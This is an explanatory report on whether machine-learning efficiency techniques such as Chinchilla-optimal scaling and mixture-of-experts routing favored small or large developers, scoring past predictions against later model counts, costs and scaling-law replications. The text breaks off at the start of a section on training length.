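# Who Gained from Machine-Learning Efficiency Techniques: Past Predictions Checked Against the Record

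## What it means for a technique to favor small or large actors

An efficiency technique lowers the computation, memory or time a machine-learning model needs to reach a given level of performance. Some techniques reduce the resources needed to train a model, while others reduce those needed to adapt it to a new task or to run it. Some of the best-known techniques from the era of large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) are Chinchilla-optimal scaling, a rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data; mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text; FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out a central calculation on graphics chips; LoRA, a way to adapt an existing model with fewer resources; and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save space. In January 2025, the Chinese company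 DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with models that combined several such techniques.

When a new efficiency technique appears, people predict whether it will favor the companies with the largest budgets, developers with less money, or anyone with a single graphics card. They then base decisions on these predictions. A foundation may fund work on cheap training because it hopes to help universities. A laboratory may publish a method or keep it secret depending on who it expects will benefit. Regulators who watch only the largest training runs assume that dangerous capabilities will stay confined to those runs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) expects this to hold only for a time, because falling costs later let others develop the same capabilities.

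### Models, computation and memory

A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers called parameters. Most of these are weights, which set the strength of the connections between the network's nodes. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, developers run an enormous body of text through the network while an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the next token a little better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

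Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It takes far less computation than the original training, typically under 1% as much for the methods that Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Inference is using the model after training. A single answer takes little computation, but a popular service has to produce a great many answers.

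Researchers count training computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. A common approximation, which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 170 billion tokens takes about 10²² FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Pilz and colleagues. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶, as Inside Privacy reports in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

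A developer with little computing power can spread a computation over more weeks, but a shortage of memory is harder to work around. To run a model at full speed, a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most machine-learning computation, has to hold the model's parameters in its own memory. Many models use two bytes per parameter, so 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and processing text requires additional memory. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes, enough for at most 16 billion parameters at two bytes each.

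The owner of such a card also needs a model to run on it, which someone else has to supply. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, the public can download, so anyone with enough memory can run and modify it. Its training data and code may still be private, so it is not necessarily open-source. The developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them.

### Who the actors are

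A frontier developer trains models at or near the largest computing budgets of its time. A smaller developer trains its own models on a much smaller budget. An adapter or local user only fine-tunes or runs other people's models, on modest hardware. A cloud provider owns chips in bulk and rents them out or runs models for paying customers. Pilz and colleagues similarly divide actors into large compute investors, secondary actors and compute-limited actors, but they sort only by spending on training, which leaves out the cloud provider.

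Cloud providers may capture much of the benefit of cheaper inference. If a technique halves the memory each customer's request occupies, and memory was the bottleneck, a provider can serve twice as many customers from the same machines. Someone at home with one card might be able to process a longer document or run a somewhat larger model. Both gain, but knowing that the technique makes inference cheaper isn't enough to tell who gains more. The categories also overlap. Google and Amazon design their own chips and sell access to them, and their internal teams probably pay less for that hardware than outside customers do.

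### Compute-equivalent gain

Comparing gains across such different actors requires a common unit. Davidson and colleagues use the compute-equivalent gain. They measure the performance of a model trained without the technique using an amount of computation C, then the performance of a model that has the same C and also the technique. Next, they estimate the computation C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the better result. The gain is C′/C. If a technique improves a model as much as using five times the computation would, the gain is 5.

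One of Davidson and colleagues' cases is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on some tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training computation, so the gain on those tests was above 20. The gain is narrow, because a calculator helps with little besides arithmetic, whereas more training computation tends to help with all kinds of tasks. Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain only at the model sizes used in the original papers, and they left open how it changes with scale.

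Who benefits most from a technique depends on whether its gain changes with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. If g(C) is the gain for an actor with compute budget C, the new technique lets that actor do what would previously have taken g(C) × C, which is the actor's effective compute. (Gundlach and colleagues index the gain by the budget under the old method, not the new one. The two conventions agree when the gain is constant, but otherwise they place the same multiplier at different points on the compute axis.) Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, apply effective compute to a whole field. They estimate that better image-recognition algorithms doubled it about every nine months, with an uncertainty range from under four months to over two years.

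A technique has scale-asymmetry if g differs between small and large budgets. Suppose a small actor has 10²² FLOP and a large one has 10²⁵, a thousand times as much.

| Case | Small actor's effective compute (FLOP) | Large actor's effective compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | 10²² | 10²⁵ | 1,000 |
| g = 3 for both | 3 × 10²² | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1,000 |
| g = 2 for the small actor, 4 for the large | 2 × 10²² | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2,000 |
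| g = 4 for the small actor, 2 for the large | 4 × 10²² | 2 × 10²⁵ | 500 |

If a technique triples both actors' effective compute, the thousandfold gap between them is unchanged. If it doubles the small actor's effective compute and quadruples the large actor's, the gap doubles, even though the small actor has more than before. Gundlach and colleagues measured both patterns in real techniques.

Counting FLOP misses some kinds of savings. Gundlach and colleagues point out that FlashAttention cuts time and energy without changing the number of operations. LoRA and quantization save mostly memory. The same question can be asked about a budget of gigabytes or hours, but the benefit may come in jumps. For someone with a single card, a memory saving can be useful only if it's large enough to make the model fit.

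### The access effect and the performance effect

Even a technique with no scale-asymmetry has two effects that suggest opposite answers about whom it favors. Pilz and colleagues describe them for computation, adapting an argument about data from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020). Performance p rises with investment i along a curve, p = f(i), that reflects both the price of hardware and the efficiency of algorithms. Progress in either raises the whole curve. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance takes less investment, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that any actor, including the richest, gets more performance from a given investment.

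Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021, almost anyone could afford to train the 2017 classifier, but a laboratory with $1,000 to spend could train a more accurate one. Both effects can hold at once because they are the same shift in the curve relating spending to capability, measured along different axes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress in both ways, as the fall in computation needed for a fixed capability and as the rise in capability for a fixed amount of computation.

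Pilz and colleagues follow three actors over time: a large investor, a secondary actor and an individual. At first nobody can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the secondary actor, and finally the individual, by which time the other two have moved well beyond it. All three gain, but their ranking stays the same. In this scenario, the claim "It helps small actors" is true in absolute terms, because each small actor can do more than it could before, but false in relative terms, because its position among rivals has not improved.

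The story depends on all actors getting the same improvements and keeping their spending constant, and neither condition holds very well. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023, so some improvements reach outsiders late or through leaks. The largest investors have also raised their spending faster than others. But a large developer that releases its weights gives small actors a capability they could never have afforded to train. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, conclude that efficiency gains do not erode competitive advantage in any straightforward way, and that it is far from clear how competition will develop.

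The same improvement in performance can also be worth more to some companies than to others. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a method that raises user engagement by 5% for every company that adopts it. A company with a hundred million users gains far more from it than one with ten thousand. Thresholds can have a similar effect. If a self-driving car is worth nothing until it is safe enough to sell, an improvement that makes only the leading company's cars safe enough concentrates the market, even though every company's cars got better.

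### Why relative position needs a stated measure

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) expect small actors to catch up anyway. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, they argue that returns to computation diminish so strongly that even a company whose models grow exponentially faster than everyone else's will end up with little advantage. The intuition is that as performance nears its maximum, the leader has little room to improve. For example, software has recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model could gain less than one percentage point.

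Whether the argument holds depends on what one measures. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper bound, such as a test score that stops at 100%. All three people who wrote the earlier paper also worked on this one. For an unbounded measure that grows smoothly enough, the gap closes only if the measure rises more slowly than log log C, which is very slow. Chess has measures of both kinds. Any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, so the gap has gone if the measure is beating humans, but ratings of engines against one another can keep rising.

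Whether a technique favors small or large actors can depend on how the gap between them is measured. Suppose a small actor has 10²² FLOP, a large actor has 10²⁵, and the part of a model's prediction error that training can remove is proportional to C^−0.154, where C is effective compute. The exponent comes from a 2022 scaling study by Hoffmann and colleagues, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite it. If a technique multiplies the small actor's effective compute by 2 and the large actor's by 4, the ratio of their effective compute doubles, but the difference between their errors shrinks by about 5% because the large actor has less error left to remove. The difference in how many times each actor has halved its error grows by 10%, and this measure is closer to what matters for someone who needs a system to run unattended for a long time. If the technique instead multiplies both actors'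 effective compute by 3, the difference in error shrinks by 16% and the difference in halvings stays the same.

Fogelson and colleagues add that a gap can widen for years before it closes, so a proof of eventual convergence is little help in determining who gains from a particular technique by a particular date. They also note that if the bounded measure is the right one, export controls on chips only delay a rival, whereas the controls can maintain a lasting gap if the unbounded measure is right.

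Relative position can also be measured as a lag in time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index. That gap was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier comparison, which covered models up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though perhaps somewhat worse in real use than on tests. Lags are easy to understand, but a constant lag can hide a growing difference in capability if progress speeds up. These figures are also the net result of everything that happened in the field, so they can't be attributed to any single technique.

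### How to score a prediction

A prediction counts only if it has a date, names a beneficiary and makes a claim that later events could contradict. A remark that some method will "democratize AI" does not meet the last two conditions unless the speaker adds who will be able to do what. In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) wrote up, Ahmad Osman made a forecast that meets all three. He expects that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models of its day. The beneficiary is a person with one card, and anyone can check the claim at the end of 2027.

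This report scores each prediction separately on absolute gain and relative position, or on just one if the prediction covers only one. The score for absolute gain depends on whether the named actor could afterwards do more with the same money or hardware. The score for relative position depends on whether the actor moved closer to its rivals, on a measure stated in the verdict. Osman's forecast could earn full marks for absolute gain, but it makes no claim about relative position because it does not mention how far the frontier will have moved by 2027. Most of these techniques spread at the same time as several others, and while budgets were growing much larger. The record is therefore often enough to establish that an actor gained while using a technique, but only sometimes that the technique changed the actor's position relative to its rivals.

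Each case also records whether a prediction came before, at, or after the technique's release. Predictions at release appear in the paper, the announcement, or the impact statement, a short passage on social consequences that some conferences ask authors to include. A correct prediction after release deserves less credit, because the first adopters may already have shown who is benefiting. Predictions before release are scarce, because outsiders cannot forecast the effects of a method they have not heard of, and its developers seldom publish a view on who will benefit before they publish the method.

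## Chinchilla-optimal scaling: a prediction that many more groups could train large models

Before training a language model, a developer has to choose how large to make it and how much text to train it on. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the computation needed for each token, so a fixed computing budget then covers half as many tokens. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for this choice that strongly favored size. In March 2022, DeepMind, a London laboratory belonging to Google's parent company, corrected the rule and found that the large models of the day were too big and had been trained on too little text. Using the correction required no new chips or software, so anyone who read DeepMind's paper could aim for a better model on the same budget or an equally good one on a smaller budget. By the end of that year, one forecaster thought that as many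 as a hundred more developers might build models like GPT-3 by August 2024.

### From the Kaplan rule to Chinchilla

Under the Kaplan rule, the number of parameters N grows in proportion to C^0.73 and the number of training tokens D in proportion to C^0.27, where C is the training computation in FLOP. A developer with ten times the computation would build a model more than five times as large but train it on less than twice as much text. In practice, developers mostly added parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion, and Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

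To check the rule, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each, using more text for the smaller models. Loss had a clear minimum at an intermediate size and was higher for models that were too small or too large to be trained on enough text. The best model size and the best amount of text both grew roughly with the square root of the compute budget, so a developer with ten times the budget should make each about three times as large.

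They also fitted a formula to their results:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The constant 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the last term is the loss added by having limited training text.

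The best split follows from this formula and the approximation C = 6ND. At the optimum, moving a little computation from text to parameters lowers one penalty by as much as it raises the other, which happens when 0.34 × 406.4 / N^0.34 equals 0.28 × 410.7 / D^0.28. Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving gives N proportional to C^0.45 and D proportional to C^0.55, which is again close to equal growth.

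For Gopher, the formula gives a penalty of 0.05 for limited parameters and 0.25 for limited text, so DeepMind had put most of its effort into the smaller problem. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as Gopher. Its penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, a lower total. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It also beat Gopher on 58 of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another large collection. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only two models at full scale, but Chinchilla did better than Gopher, as they had predicted before training it.

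Kaplan's team had gone wrong partly because of how they set the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually so that it is small by the end of training. Kaplan's team used one schedule, suited to long runs, for every model. A model measured partway through had not yet trained at the low final rates, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. Most of their models were also very small, and they did not count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model.

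### What people predicted in 2022

Hoffmann and colleagues made the fairly modest prediction that Chinchilla's smaller size would make it much easier to use on smaller hardware. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes and Gopher 560, so Chinchilla fits on two 80-gigabyte data-center GPUs, while Gopher needs at least seven. Neither would fit on a home computer. DeepMind also stated in the same paper that it would not release Chinchilla, so outsiders could not use it anyway.

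A commentator who explained the paper online within days of its release made bolder predictions. He or she expected that services like GPT-3 should cost at most a third as much to run at the same quality, which might make new uses profitable. Engineering should also get easier, since collecting more text is simpler than splitting an ever-larger model across thousands of machines. The commentator added that nobody should build a larger language model for at least a few years, because under the new rule a model with 520 billion parameters made sense only with about 60 times Gopher's computation. Another commentator, writing about a week after the paper, thought that better returns would lead the big companies to put more computation into large models. This is the performance effect, and it suggests that the big companies would benefit rather than many new groups.

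In September, Nardo (2022) predicted in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* that developers would adopt the new rule and therefore run short of text. Nardo assumed that 3.2 trillion tokens of public text existed and expected developers to exhaust them around the end of 2023. After that, companies with large private collections of text, such as Facebook, Google and Apple, would have an advantage over OpenAI, DeepMind and EleutherAI, a research collective that trained open models.

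The forecast of a hundred developers came from a late-2022 study of how GPT-3-like models spread. It is the most useful of these predictions to check because it includes a number, a date and the reasoning behind both.

### What a GPT-3 equivalent should have cost

The forecaster started from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives a parameter penalty of 0.061 and a text penalty of 0.251, for a loss of about 2.00. The forecaster then looked for the model that reaches the same loss with the least compute. Its two penalties must also add up to 0.312, and at the best split the text penalty is 0.34/0.28, or 1.21, times the parameter penalty. The parameter penalty is therefore 0.141 and the text penalty 0.171. These correspond to 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, and six times their product is about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10²³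 FLOP, so the smaller model needs about a third as much compute.

The forecaster estimated that, at that level, the final training run would cost about $290,000 on a developer's own hardware or $960,000 on rented machines. GPT-3's final run had cost perhaps $12 million, although much of that difference came from better chips. To estimate how many developers could afford a run, the forecaster used a rule of thumb that a threefold fall in price might bring the model within reach of ten times as many actors, because money is very unevenly distributed. About ten had built GPT-3-like models by August 2022, so about 100 more might do so in the next two years. The forecaster then cut this to 20, by intuition, to allow for a shortage of skilled people.

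The formula turned out to be the weakest part of the calculation. In a 2024 replication attempt, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. They got noticeably different constants:

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

The original version already hinted at a problem, because it implies nearly 80 tokens per parameter for a GPT-3 equivalent, while DeepMind's other methods and Chinchilla itself suggest about 20. The new constants remove this discrepancy and also reduce the saving.

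| | GPT-3 as trained | Best split, 2022 constants | Best split, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 15 billion | 41 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.2 trillion | 780 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 79 | 19 |
| Training FLOP | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Saving | – | 3-fold | 1.6-fold |

This matters a lot for the forecast because the rule of thumb magnifies any error in the estimated saving. If a threefold fall in cost brings in ten times as many developers, the number of developers rises with slightly more than the square of the saving. A 1.6-fold saving would then multiply the number of developers by only about 2.8, adding roughly 28 developers instead of 100.

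Even so, the forecast of the compute needed to match GPT-3 held up very well. In February 2023, Meta introduced the LLaMA family of models, including one with 13 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. That model beat GPT-3 on most tests after about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP of training, slightly less than the forecaster had thought necessary. Under the 2024 constants, better allocation alone couldn't have achieved this, so Meta's improvements in data and architecture probably account for part of the result.

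### Why the gain grows with the budget

Groups with smaller budgets than GPT-3's would save less than threefold, because the Kaplan rule and the DeepMind rule nearly agree at the small scales where Kaplan's team ran its experiments and diverge at larger ones. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives about 270 million parameters and 6 billion tokens, which is close to the optimum. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it gives 1.2 trillion parameters and only 140 billion tokens, or about one token for every nine parameters.

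Gundlach and colleagues turned this divergence into a compute-equivalent gain. They assumed DeepMind's formula is true, calculated the loss of a model that follows the Kaplan rule at a given budget, and worked out how much computation the best split would need to reach the same loss. The middle column below follows their equation. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with the constants from the 2024 replication.

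| Budget under the Kaplan rule (FLOP) | Gain, 2022 constants | Gain, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 | 7.8 |

Gundlach and colleagues highlight the 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of the budget of a typical notable model in 2023. The largest runs that year used far more, with GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The new constants cut the gains by about half at the two largest budgets in the table, but the gain rises steadily with the budget under either set of constants. Following the Kaplan rule wasted almost none of a university group's compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP but most of a company's at 10²⁴.

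Companies followed the Kaplan rule only partly. At GPT-3's budget, the rule would have called for about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. OpenAI chose a much less lopsided split, so its potential saving was threefold on the 2022 constants, compared with the elevenfold that the same method gives for a model that followed the rule strictly. Nardo looked at 45 language models from 2018 to 2022 and found that their sizes generally fell between those given by the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules. The scale asymmetry is therefore real but smaller in practice than in the table.

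Large developers still had the most to save. Nardo estimated from the original formula that PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from the Google Brain team, could have reached the same loss with a quarter of the computation. That would have saved about $9 million of a $12 million training run. Nardo blamed the waste on DeepMind's failure to share its results with Google Brain, even though both had the same parent company. If so, DeepMind also gained from knowing the rule earlier than others.

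### How many developers arrived

Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) lists 32 models above 10²³ FLOP by 2022 and 127 by October 2024. It also lists 94 more that probably passed that level, but whose developers had not published enough to confirm it. The number of large models grew at least fourfold in about two years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 that had probably passed the same level by May 2025.

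The forecast was about developers, though, and one developer can train many models. The 2024 figures imply 95 confirmed new models since 2022, or at most 189 if all the unconfirmed ones are included. A hundred new developers would have averaged fewer than two each, which seems unlikely because Meta alone had released a dozen downloadable models of this size by April 2024 (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models*). Twenty new developers would have averaged between five and nine each, which looks too high for companies that had only just started. The number of new developers is most likely between the two forecasts and closer to 20, as the corrected formula would also have predicted.

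Few of the newcomers were small in the ordinary sense. Of the 81 confirmed models that Rahman and colleagues had found by April 2024, companies built 71, universities two, government institutions two, and collaborations between companies and universities six. The forecaster had thought that a group like EleutherAI could now train a GPT-3 equivalent if it could collect enough text. This was reasonable on cost alone, since Rahman and colleagues estimated that 10²³ FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But universities and volunteers mostly did not train models at this scale.

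It's hard to say how much of the growth came from Chinchilla, because chips also got cheaper and the success of ChatGPT from late 2022 brought in a great deal of money. A fixed threshold of 10²³ FLOP is also an awkward test of a technique that reduces the FLOP a model needs. The LLaMA model that matched GPT-3 falls just below that threshold, so the count leaves out one of the best examples of what the forecaster had in mind.

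The forecast was right that more developers would reach GPT-3's level, and 20 was a much better guess than 100. It made no claim about relative position, and the newcomers did not obviously gain in that respect. *Compute-intensive models*, a table also from Epoch AI, lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well over a thousand times GPT-3's training computation. The commentator who foresaw more spending on large models was right about the direction. But Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that training computation for notable models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, so the big developers would probably have spent much more even without the new rule.

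The prediction about model size was more accurate than the reasoning behind it. PaLM narrowly broke the size record in April 2022, but Google had trained it before the DeepMind paper came out. For more than two years afterwards, no developer confirmed a larger model of the ordinary kind, which uses all its parameters for every token. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, had 405 billion. The larger models that did appear used a mixture of experts. The commentator had expected computation to be the obstacle, but Llama 3.1 took about 66 times Gopher's computation, enough for a model of over 500 billion parameters under the new rule. Engineering at the frontier did not get easier either. Meta used 16,384 GPUs for Llama 3.1, and xAI used about 100,000 for Grok-3.

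### Training past the optimum

Nardo wrongly predicted that developers would adopt the DeepMind rule. They moved toward it, then went past it, training small models on far more text than the rule recommends.

The rule shows how to get the lowest loss from a given amount of training compute, but it ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP to read or produce one token, so training it on D tokens and serving T tokens over its lifetime takes about 6ND + 2NT FLOP in total. The larger T is, the more compute a developer can save by training a smaller model on more text to reach the same quality. Meta gave this reason for LLaMA in 2023. The same year, Nikhil Sardana and colleagues at MosaicML, a company that trained models for other businesses, added serving compute to the scaling formula in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*.

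For the GPT-3 equivalent, the 2024 constants give a compute-optimal model of 41 billion parameters, trained with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A model half that size reaches the same loss with about 2.1 trillion tokens and 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Training it takes only 29% more compute, and it then needs half as much compute for each token it processes in use. After about 1.3 trillion tokens of use, which a popular service can process quickly, the smaller model has used less compute overall.

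More training text cannot fully make up for a model having too few parameters. By the same formula, a model with fewer than about 6 billion parameters could not match GPT-3 however much text it was trained on, though better data and training methods can lower that threshold. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, some on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found that quality kept improving even at that ratio.

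Developers have since gone a long way in this direction, especially with small models.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA 13B | 2023 | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 77 |
| Nemotron-4 15B (NVIDIA) | 2024 | 15 billion | 8 trillion | 530 |
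| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | 2026 | 40 billion active | 28.5 trillion | 710 |

GLM-5 is a mixture of experts that stores 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion for each token. If one counts all of them, it had only 38 training tokens per parameter, so the ratio depends heavily on which parameters one counts. Llama 3.1 405B stayed fairly close to the DeepMind rule because Meta built it to be as capable as its budget allowed. The smaller models were for people who cared about the cost of running them.

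These training sets also show that Nardo's forecast about data was wrong. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on nearly five times the 3.2 trillion tokens that were supposed to be all the public text available. Developers found more text than Nardo expected, and some generated their own. OpenAI, which Nardo thought would be at a disadvantage, released GPT-4 in March 2023 and was still among the leaders in 2026.

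People who run models on their own hardware gained the most from this practice. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 would need 350 gigabytes, LLaMA 13B needs 26, and Qwen3 8B needs 16, which fits on a good gaming card. The prediction that models would be easier to use on smaller hardware therefore came true for a much wider group than Hoffmann and colleagues could have meant in 2022, but only because Meta, Alibaba and others paid for the extra training and released the weights. Cloud providers also gained. The prediction that serving a model of GPT-3's quality would become at least three times cheaper was cautious, because a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 13 times less computation per token than GPT-3.

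The effect was less welcome for smaller developers who train their own models. Under the DeepMind rule, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 160 billion tokens and less than 10²² FLOP, an amount of compute many universities could afford. Qwen3 8B took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly three times as much as Chinchilla, DeepMind's flagship in 2022. A small laboratory can download Qwen3 8B for free, but it would need a similar amount of compute to train a rival from scratch in the same way.

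## Mixture of experts: a formula that predicted the wrong direction

Because a mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token, it can be much larger than an ordinary model without needing much more computation. In January 2021, three researchers at Google described one with 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3. A year later, a team at DeepMind trained a range of smaller ones and fitted a formula to the results. The formula implied that the design would help less as models grew, and would not help at all past a certain size. Later studies that also varied how long the models trained found that the saving in computation grows with the computing budget for training.

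### How routing works

Most language models are Transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a common layout, the feed-forward network holds two-thirds of the layer's parameters.

To build a mixture of experts, a developer replaces the feed-forward network with several such networks, called experts, and adds a small network called a router. When a token reaches the layer as a list of numbers h, the router computes a score for each expert. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights g. Only these k experts process the token, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs:

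y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h), summed over the k chosen experts

The next token may go to different experts, and each layer has its own router. Developers don't assign subjects to the experts, which learn together with the router during training. Without correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts while the rest learn little, so developers add a penalty for uneven use or raise the scores of underused experts.

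The active parameters are the ones a single token uses, including those in attention. Suppose attention has 4 units of parameters and the feed-forward network has 8, so the ordinary layer has 12. If 64 experts, each the size of that feed-forward network, replace it and each token uses one expert, the layer stores 4 + 64 × 8 = 516 units but still uses 12 per token. Computation per token barely changes, because it depends on the active parameters and the router adds very little. Memory grows 43-fold, because the next token could need any expert, so all of them must be kept in memory. Researchers call such models sparse and ordinary ones dense.

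### The formula of 2022

For *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), Clark, de las Casas and colleagues at DeepMind trained 168 models, each on 130 billion tokens. The models had between 15 million and 1.3 billion active parameters and up to 512 experts per routed layer. The team compared three kinds of router. S-BASE learns its scores and spreads tokens evenly across the experts. RL-R learns by reinforcement, with a reward for choices that lead to good predictions. HASH follows a fixed rule based on each token's number in the vocabulary.

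Routing helped at every size. A model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts did about as well as a dense model with 370 million. But the benefit shrank as the models grew. With S-BASE, doubling the number of experts cut the loss by about 2.4% for the smallest models and 1.3% for the largest. Clark and colleagues captured this in a formula, given here without a correction they made for very small and very large numbers of experts:

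log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

L is the loss, N is the number of active parameters, and E is the number of experts. The effect of adding experts is b + c log N. Because b is negative, adding experts lowers the loss, but c is positive, so the benefit shrinks as N grows. The benefit reaches zero at N = 10^(−b/c), and the formula predicts that routing does not help models larger than that.

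The cutoff is extremely sensitive to small errors because its formula uses b divided by c as an exponent. The table shows the cutoff recalculated from the coefficients Clark and colleagues published, which they gave to three decimal places, and then with c 0.001 higher and lower.

| Router | b | c | Published cutoff | From rounded b and c | c higher by 0.001 | c lower by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
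| S-BASE | −0.108 | 0.009 | 937 billion | 1,000 billion | 63 billion | 32,000 billion |
| RL-R | −0.126 | 0.012 | 85 billion | 32 billion | 5 billion | 285 billion |
| HASH | −0.136 | 0.012 | 83 billion | 215 billion | 29 billion | 2,300 billion |

Rounding alone moves two of the three cutoffs by a factor of more than two. A change of 0.001 in c puts the S-BASE cutoff anywhere from well below the size of GPT-3 to far above any existing model. Clark and colleagues warned that a small error in b could shift the cutoff by orders of magnitude. As a check, they trained one RL-R model with 7 billion active parameters, and it still clearly beat its dense counterpart.

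They also warned that the numbers held only for 130 billion training tokens and that the cutoff should rise with more tokens. Their appendix has some evidence for this. When they trained their smallest HASH models on four times as much text, the loss fell by a further 0.05 without routing and by 0.07 with 512 experts.

Training length mattered a great deal. A model at the cutoff, with 937 billion active parameters and 130 billion training tokens, would have about one token for every seven parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, it would have about 20 tokens per parameter, so anyone following the rule would not train such a model. Jordan Hoffmann and several others who worked on the routing study published the rule a month after that study.

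Clark and colleagues did not predict who would gain. They recommended routing for any model with up to 1.3 billion active parameters, and expected it to remain useful beyond 900 billion. But they also found that the gain shrinks with size, which would mean that developers with small budgets benefit more than those with large ones. Later work overturned the finding that the gain shrinks.

### What changed when training length varied

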